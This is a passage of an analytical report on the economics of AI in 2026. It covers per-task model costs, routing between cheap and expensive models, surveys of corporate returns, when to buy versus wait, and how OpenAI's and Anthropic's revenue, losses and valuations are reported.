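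Published costs are uncertain. *AI #172*, a newsletter from June 2026, quotes Dawn Song, who leads the Agents' Last Exam project, as saying that Fable 5 costs about $15.70 per task, GPT-5.5 $3.80 and Composer 2.5, a coding model, $1.33. Snorkel AI's total for Fable 5 works out to nearly twice Song's figure per task. Snorkel AI also warns that Anthropic may have served a weaker variant of Fable 5 during the test.

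Spending more doesn't reliably produce better work. On a 3D design test reported in *Frontier3DBench* (2026), OpenAI's Sol scored 66.0 at about $1 per task, while Astra scored 63.9 at $5.58 and Opus 62.3 at $21.17.

Amazon's Ergo gives a company a clearer choice between quality and price. Amazon (2026) released the model's weights on 1 December and tested it on software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of training. Ergo passed 65.4% of them, compared with 85.3% for Opus 5.5. Ergo cost $1.41 per task. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that this was a tenth of the cost of Opus, which implies that Opus cost about $14 per task.

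Ergo is worth $27 a task and Opus $44 when a person would cost $100 a task, checking costs $20, and the checker misses a tenth of failures, with each missed failure costing $500. Ergo is $13 cheaper to run, but its extra failures cost more than that. On a task that costs $20 for a person to do and $3 to check, and where failures do no serious harm, Ergo is worth almost $9 and Opus roughly nothing.

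If an automatic test can tell good work from bad, the company could also run Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus. The average cost per task would be $1.41 + 34.6% × $14.10, or about $6.30, and the pair should solve at least as many tasks as Opus alone. However, this depends on the test being reliable, and code that passes automatic tests often fails human review.

Ergo's 20-point deficit would have been hard to predict from public benchmarks. In Amazon's measurements, Ergo scored higher than Opus on DeepSWE, a public coding test, with 74.2% against 71.3%. The deficit was much larger on Amazon's very long tasks, where Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus 60.1. These are the seller's own figures, and another company's tasks could give a different result.

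In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Bien ran Ergo and Opus once each on an agent that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo cost $0.21 to $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, a smaller saving than Amazon's figures suggest. Opus found 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, and it asked before including a personal topic that Ergo included without asking. The price difference was less than a dollar, or about a minute of an editor's time at $60 an hour.

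*AI #172* argues that sending each task to the cheapest adequate model is usually a mistake, even for companies that do it fairly well. At the example's 4,000 attempts a year, saving $2 per attempt is worth $8,000, and the engineering time needed to maintain the system could easily cost that much. A company with millions of small tasks has a stronger case for it.

Setting a limit on each run is a simpler way to save money. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) gave agents long command-line tasks and found that most of the money was spent on tasks they never solved. Agents resend a growing history at each step, so later steps cost more. The first hour accounted for 18% of spending and 58% of successes, while the third accounted for 51% of spending and 21% of successes.

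GPT-6 Astra cost about $400 per attempt and $838 per solved task, which implies that it solved a little under half of the 77 tasks. If its spending and successes followed the overall pattern, the third hour added about ten percentage points to its success rate for roughly $200 per task. The third hour would then be worth paying for only when a person would charge more than about $2,000 to do the task.

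### What companies report about returns

A company without trial results might look at how other deployments have turned out. *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT NANDA, claimed that 95% of corporate AI pilots showed no return, and news outlets widely repeated the figure. MIT NANDA is a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents.

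The report drew on 52 interviews, 153 survey responses from senior leaders, and about 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, which were not a random sample of companies. Its 5% success rate is a share of all the organisations in the study, including those that never ran a pilot. About 60% of organisations had considered an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into lasting use, which is a quarter of those that ran pilots. About 40% had successfully deployed general chatbots.

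The report also looked for a measurable effect on profit, which many useful deployments would not have. The company in the example spends $1 million a year on its 10,000 tasks and gains $20,000 in the first year, a 2% saving in one department that would be almost impossible to find in the company's accounts. Its managers could truthfully report no measurable return. The 95% figure is reasonable evidence that few companies could point to large profits from custom AI in mid-2025, but it does little to show that the tools don't work.

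Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a broader 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. In it, 88% of respondents said their organisation used AI in at least one part of the business, up from 78% a year earlier. Among those whose organisations used it regularly, 38% said AI had improved costs and 36% said it had improved profitability. Another 36% had seen no effect on profitability, and about a quarter didn't know.

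These answers are more favourable than MIT NANDA's, but they are also opinions. A respondent who says AI improved profitability may have no comparison group, and the question covers older kinds of AI as well as language models. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat the results as directional. The "don't know" answers may be the most informative, because a company that doesn't measure the time spent checking AI output or the errors missed can't tell whether AI improved its profitability.

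The survey's results on agents show more clearly how early in adoption most companies were. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents reported using agents at scale, and even in IT about two-thirds said their organisation used none. The technology sector was ahead, with 24% using agents at scale in software engineering. Nearly all the survey evidence on returns therefore concerns chatbots and early pilots, and a forecaster can learn little from it about the agents of late 2026.

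A company can still use the one-in-four figure as a cautious starting point. Suppose a deployment has a 25% chance of saving $120,000 a year for three years and otherwise saves nothing. If the company spends $100,000 on integration straight away, its expected loss is $10,000 (25% × $360,000 − $100,000). If it first runs a $10,000 trial that shows whether the deployment will work, it pays for integration only in the good case, and its expected gain is $55,000 (25% × $260,000 − $10,000). No trial is perfectly reliable, but even a much less reliable one would be worth running here.

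### Buying now or waiting

Prices are falling quickly enough to tempt companies to wait. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passed 26.6% of the tasks for $602, and the newer GPT-6 Luna passed 25.0% for $21. The cost of a given result has also fallen for Anthropic's models, with Opus 4.8 passing 27.0% for $3,985 and Opus 5.5 passing 38.2% for $1,340.

Competition should push prices down further. Fried (2026), in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*, reports that US companies can now choose among downloadable models from Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and several startups, and that these models trail the best ones but have helped some businesses cut costs. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, tied with Opus 5.5 at 43.4% on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a revised set of 122 tasks.

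But a company that buys now can usually switch to next year's model when it arrives, so it doesn't have to wait to benefit from lower prices. Waiting can save it part of the integration cost if better software makes that work easier. Suppose the $100,000 integration will cost $60,000 in a year. Waiting would cut that cost by $40,000, but the company would give up the $120,000 it could have saved on the year's tasks, so it should buy now. Even if it had to discard the whole integration after a year and pay $60,000 for a new one, buying now would leave it $20,000 better off than waiting.

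The answer depends on the success rate. At 55%, with a checker who misses a tenth of failures, each task is worth $7.50 and the year's 4,000 tasks save $30,000, which is less than the $40,000 from waiting. Below 50%, the company would lose money on every task, so waiting is clearly right. Waiting is also right if the only contract on offer fixes today's token prices for several years, unless the price is low enough to make up for that.

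The calculation leaves out some effects of starting now. Employees who start now learn which tasks to delegate, and in the study by He and colleagues, output rose with experience of using AI. But a badly chosen first project can make employees reluctant to try a second. The forecast of next year's model is also uncertain by much more than the difference between 55% and 70%, so the company shouldn't base a long delay on a particular prediction.

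A company that decides to wait can keep its 100 sample tasks and run each major new model on them, for about $500 in model costs plus the graders' time. In this example, a year's savings exceed the $40,000 gain from waiting once the success rate passes about 57%. With only 100 tasks, however, a model whose true rate is 50% could easily score 57%. A score of about 67% would put the whole 95% range above the threshold.

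## Forecasting AI revenue and returns for investors

A company that uses AI can measure its own savings, but an investor has to forecast how much of those savings AI companies will collect as revenue and how much of that revenue will be left after computing costs. Published figures are hard to use for this because AI companies count revenue and losses in ways that can differ by billions of dollars.

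### Annualised revenue and partner sales

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. Annualised revenue is what a company would receive over 12 months if revenue continued at the rate of a recent quarter, month or even day.

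*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion. That is an annual rate of $40 billion, yet the company told investors that its annual rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of September. The two figures can both be right if sales grew during the quarter. For example, monthly revenue of $2.5 billion, $3.3 billion and $4.2 billion adds up to $10 billion, and the last month's revenue is an annual rate of about $50 billion.

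If OpenAI's sales stay at an annual rate of $50 billion throughout the fourth quarter, it will report $12.5 billion for the quarter, 25% more than in the third. An investor who saw only the quarterly totals would think the company was still growing quickly, although all of that growth had happened by the end of September.

OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage based on recent data. Customers can cut their usage at any time, so part of the figure is a forecast.

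Sales through partners cause a bigger discrepancy. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected that figure in October. The lower figure came from recalculating OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, because investors wanted to compare the two companies, and did not reflect any lost sales.

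When a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Suppose the provider keeps $20 and running the model costs $50. The AI company earns $30 either way, but its profit margin is 30% by Anthropic's method and 37.5% by OpenAI's. Both methods comply with US accounting rules.

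How expensive OpenAI looks depends on which of these figures an investor uses. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that the company was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November. That is 31 times its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate, 25 times its annualised revenue, and 18 times the $70 billion figure.

### Losses and adjusted losses

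Anthropic filed for its stock-market listing in October 2026, which gave investors the first detailed view of its accounts. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports four results for the first half of the year that could each appear in a headline:

| Measure | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net loss | −$80.7 billion |
| Operating loss | −$0.7 billion |
| Adjusted operating profit | +$1.6 billion |
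| Cash flow from operations | +$3.9 billion |

Most of the net loss, $72.4 billion, is an accounting charge. Anthropic had issued notes that their holders could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as the company did. The charge used no cash and is weak evidence of whether selling AI is profitable, but the conversion does leave other shareholders with a smaller part of the company.

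The adjusted profit leaves out charitable donations and share-based pay. Share-based pay uses no cash, but it is a cost to investors because each new share reduces their portion of future profits. In the third quarter, Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15% and an operating loss of $567 million, so these adjustments totaled about $3.1 billion.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter. This excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 金融界. Including that pay gives the $13.5 billion loss that Landymore reports.

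OpenAI's adjusted loss grew by $0.8 billion even though its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109%. Its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its costs by $4.1 billion, so it spent about $1.24 more for each extra dollar of revenue. Some of that spending pays for future models, but growth will increase the loss until that $1.24 falls below $1.

Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, cites a Financial Times report of internal projections that the company will use up about $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. After the $45 billion for 2026, that averages $58 billion a year from 2027 to 2030, and $130 billion would last a little over two years at that rate. The projections date from different months, so this is only a rough estimate of when OpenAI will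 need more money.

### Do better models bring in more revenue?

If revenue reliably followed capability, investors could use time horizons and index scores to forecast sales. The table lists each period's notable model alongside the revenue of the two largest AI developers. The revenue figures for the first two quarters of 2026 are calculated from the companies' published totals and growth rates.

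| Period | Notable model and its 50% time horizon | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | $1.2bn (six months) | – |
| Third quarter of 2025 | GPT-5, 3.6 hours | $1.4bn | about $3.6bn |
| First quarter of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours | $4.7bn | $5.7bn |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, at least 16 hours | $11.6bn | $6.7bn |
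| Third quarter of 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, about 40 hours | $17.0bn | $10.0bn |

Time horizons and revenue both rose throughout, but this is weak evidence of a link, because almost any two measures of a booming industry would rise together. Comparing the companies is more informative. In the second quarter, Anthropic's revenue grew 144% and OpenAI's 18%, although both were selling leading models. In the third quarter, Anthropic's grew 47% and OpenAI's 49%. General progress in AI can't explain why this gap opened and closed within six months.

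How a company's models compare with its rivals' explains more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter to users' dislike of several Opus models, problems with Fable's data retention, and the strength of GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in summer. His account is plausible, but he wrote it after seeing the result.

*曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026), a Chinese technology news report, dates the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 4 September, so customers could use it for less than a third of the third quarter. If September's revenue was no more than a twelfth of the $50 billion annualised figure, July and August averaged at least $2.9 billion a month, about 30% above the second quarter's monthly average. In that case, sales were already accelerating before Astra's release.

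孙 also reports that OpenAI's business revenue doubled in the third quarter while consumer revenue rose 20%, and that each now makes up about half the total. Businesses therefore supplied about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. How much businesses use OpenAI's models for coding and other paid work is probably a better early sign of its revenue than the models' scores on science questions.

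The autumn provided a better test of whether more capable models bring in more revenue. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index was higher than the earlier trend predicted, and GPT-6.2 Astra was close behind or level with it. OpenAI was therefore selling a stronger model by this measure than in September, but it was not earning more. Developers may need longer than a few weeks to adopt a model, so revenue could still rise later.

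### Why OpenAI's growth stopped

The Wall Street Journal's sources put at least part of the blame on GPT-6.2, which several early testers disliked. But OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 in November, so it can't explain why revenue was flat in October.

Price cuts fit the dates better. On 30 September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task. If a customer moves the work behind half of its bill to a model that costs a fifth as much, the bill falls by 40%, and the customer would have to do 67% more work with AI for OpenAI to earn as much as before. But The Straits Times reported that price cuts had also helped OpenAI grow in the third quarter. Lower prices can both reduce revenue and raise it, since an existing customer's bill falls immediately while new uses take time to develop.

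Rivals probably took some of the sales. Forlini cites data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, showing that Google's Neon model was gaining market share. But Neon appeared only in the second half of November, so, like GPT-6.2, it can't account for October. Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue will be a good check on this explanation. A sharp rise would suggest customers had switched, while weak growth at both companies would suggest spending on AI had slowed.

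Open-weight models, which companies can download and run themselves, are a weaker explanation for these two months. Amazon's Ergo came out too late to affect them. Earlier Chinese models could have drawn away cheap, high-volume work, but no revenue figures show how much.

Another possibility is that OpenAI couldn't get enough computing capacity to serve more customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) adds that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November. Capacity is growing quickly all the same:

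- The computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, as Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates.
- Shipments of Google's TPU chips by their manufacturing partner Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You).
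- Capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing power, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Newer chips do more of this work for the same raw power.

Over a similar twelve-month period, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew a little more than fivefold, close to the growth in capacity to run agents. Capacity could therefore have limited the industry's revenue. A capacity shortage is a less convincing explanation for OpenAI's plateau, because a company that can't meet demand would normally raise prices, and OpenAI cut them. Cutting prices during a shortage would make sense if OpenAI's cheaper models also use much less computing per task.

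Slow adoption may also matter. Landymore reports that insiders blame the flat revenue on customers not increasing their spending. A company that has given agents to its programmers may need months to change its security rules and train other departments before it can use more. But business revenue had just doubled in three months, so slow adoption doesn't explain why growth stopped so suddenly. Price cuts seem the most likely single cause, but two months of data aren't enough to be sure.

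### Working backwards from a valuation

Instead of forecasting revenue from today's sales, an investor can start with a company's price and work out what would have to happen to justify it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, and buyers paid $93.5 billion for the 1.127 billion shares that Anthropic (2026) lists in its closing statement. The calculation below assumes that an investor wants 10% a year for five years, with no dividends and no new shares:

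1. **Future value.** $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵ = $2.4 trillion.
2. **Profit.** If investors then pay 25 times annual profit, the company must earn $97 billion a year.
3. **Revenue.** At a profit margin of 25%, that takes $387 billion of revenue.
4. **Customer value.** If AI companies keep a fifth of the value they create, customers must get $1.9 trillion of benefits before paying for the service.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $68 billion at an annual rate, so it would have to grow to 5.7 times that level in five years, or 42% a year. This is far slower than its recent growth, but few companies of any size have grown that fast for five years. By 4 December, the shares were 45% above the offering price. Anthropic would need $560 billion of annual revenue to give someone who bought that day the same return.

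The margin and the multiple matter as much as growth. At a 15% margin, the revenue required at the offering price rises from $387 billion to about $640 billion. Shareholders also have limited power to push for higher profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' interests against a public benefit purpose, and its founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

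Revenue forecasts can also start from spending commitments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports an estimated $150–175 billion of computing payments on top of the $895.4 billion. If Anthropic pays the combined total of roughly $1,060 billion over eight years and spends half its revenue on computing, it needs average revenue of about $265 billion a year. If it pays over five years, it needs about $420 billion a year. The payment schedule and Anthropic's freedom to cancel or resell capacity it doesn't need therefore matter almost as much as the total.

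The same method works for the whole industry. Suppose investors expect AI companies to reach $500 billion of annual revenue:

customer value = revenue ÷ share that sellers keep = $500 billion ÷ 0.2 = $2.5 trillion

US employers paid about $12 trillion in wages and salaries in 2024, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The required value is about a fifth of that. But AI companies sell worldwide, and the International Labour Organization estimates that workers receive a little over half of the world's income, which comes to more than $50 trillion a year. The required value is less than 5% of that.

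These percentages show how much value AI would have to create. They don't predict pay cuts or layoffs, because some of that value would come from new products or better work. If all the value came from saving a fifth of workers' time, AI would have to help with $12.5 trillion of paid work, which is about as much as all US wages or roughly a quarter of the world's.

The share of customer value that sellers keep is the least certain input. In the earlier example of a delegated task, the customer paid $5 for the model and kept $30 after all other costs, so the seller received one-seventh of the $35. At that share, $500 billion of revenue requires $3.5 trillion of customer value. If sellers kept half, $1 trillion would be enough. Competition lowers the share, and better models won't necessarily let sellers raise it.

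### Earlier warnings about a revenue gap

Investors have for several years estimated how much revenue AI must earn to justify the spending on it. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital started with about $150 billion of annual chip sales by Nvidia. He doubled it to include buildings, power and other data-centre costs, and doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin. By this estimate, AI would need to bring in $600 billion a year. OpenAI's annualised revenue at the time was $3.4 billion.

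Cahn was right that revenue would take years to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. This leaves out what Google, Microsoft and others earn from AI, but even with a generous estimate for them, the total would probably be well below $600 billion. Chip purchases have also grown since 2024, so the revenue required is now higher.

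Chips bought this year can earn revenue for several years, so a revenue gap now doesn't mean the money was wasted. Suppose each year's chips pay for themselves in equal parts over four years. If purchases stay constant, four years' worth of chips are in use at any time, and the industry still needs $600 billion a year. But if purchases have been doubling every year, most of the chips in use were bought this year, and the revenue needed now is (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛) ÷ 4, or 47%, of that amount. A fast-growing industry will therefore seem to earn too little revenue whether or not it is building too much.

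In 2025 the consulting firm Bain & Company estimated that the AI industry would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for the computing power Bain expected, and that the industry would fall $800 billion short. Revenue would have to roughly double every year from $108 billion in the third quarter of 2026 to reach $2 trillion. The two companies grew faster than that over the past year. But if sellers keep a fifth of the value, $2 trillion of revenue means $10 trillion of benefits to customers within four years, which is very hard to reconcile with most estimates of AI's effect on productivity.

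The growth rates are more useful to an investor than the size of the gap. In a year when raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times, the two companies' revenue grew about twice as much. Either each chip brought in more money or these companies used a larger share of the chips. Both would help pay for the investment, but only the first would benefit the industry as a whole.

### The optimistic and sceptical cases

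Optimists can point to a company that grew twelvefold in a year while its operations generated cash. They think demand exceeds the supply of computing power and that cheaper models will open up uses nobody would pay for today. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled, and that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. OpenAI says it is in the "very early stages" of realising AI's economic potential. On this view, a flat autumn at one company is a pause while customers adjust to a price cut.

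Sceptics can accept nearly all of this and still expect poor returns, because falling prices pass the benefits to customers. AI companies commit to buying computing power for years, even though a lead in model quality may last only a few months. Anthropic also depends on a few companies for much of its revenue. Nolan reports that nearly half of it passes through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic, and that five customers provided about a quarter in the first nine months of 2026.

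The sceptics' distinction between useful and profitable is correct, and optimists often skip it when they argue from capability to share prices. But sceptics who expected revenue to stay small have been wrong. The disagreement is now mostly about margins, and the results of the next few quarters should help settle it:

| Observation by late 2027 | Supports the optimists | Supports the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
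| Sales after a large price cut | Usage grows enough to raise revenue within two quarters | Revenue stays flat or falls |
| OpenAI's cost per extra dollar of revenue | Falls well below $1 | Stays above $1 |
| Combined revenue as new chips arrive | Keeps pace with capacity | Lags behind while chips sit idle or rent cheaply |
| Customers' spending after a year of use | Grows in most companies | Shrinks once trial budgets end |

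A checkable forecast could cover the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in the third quarter of 2027, using each company's current accounting method. Growth of 20% a quarter, less than half the latest rate, would take revenue from $27 billion to about $56 billion. The AI Digest survey's forecast of 2025 revenue was wrong by 0.9 doublings, and using that as the typical error gives an 80% range of roughly $25 billion to $125 billion, though one past error is weak evidence for a range. At the low end, revenue would be slightly lower than today's, even after another year of better models.
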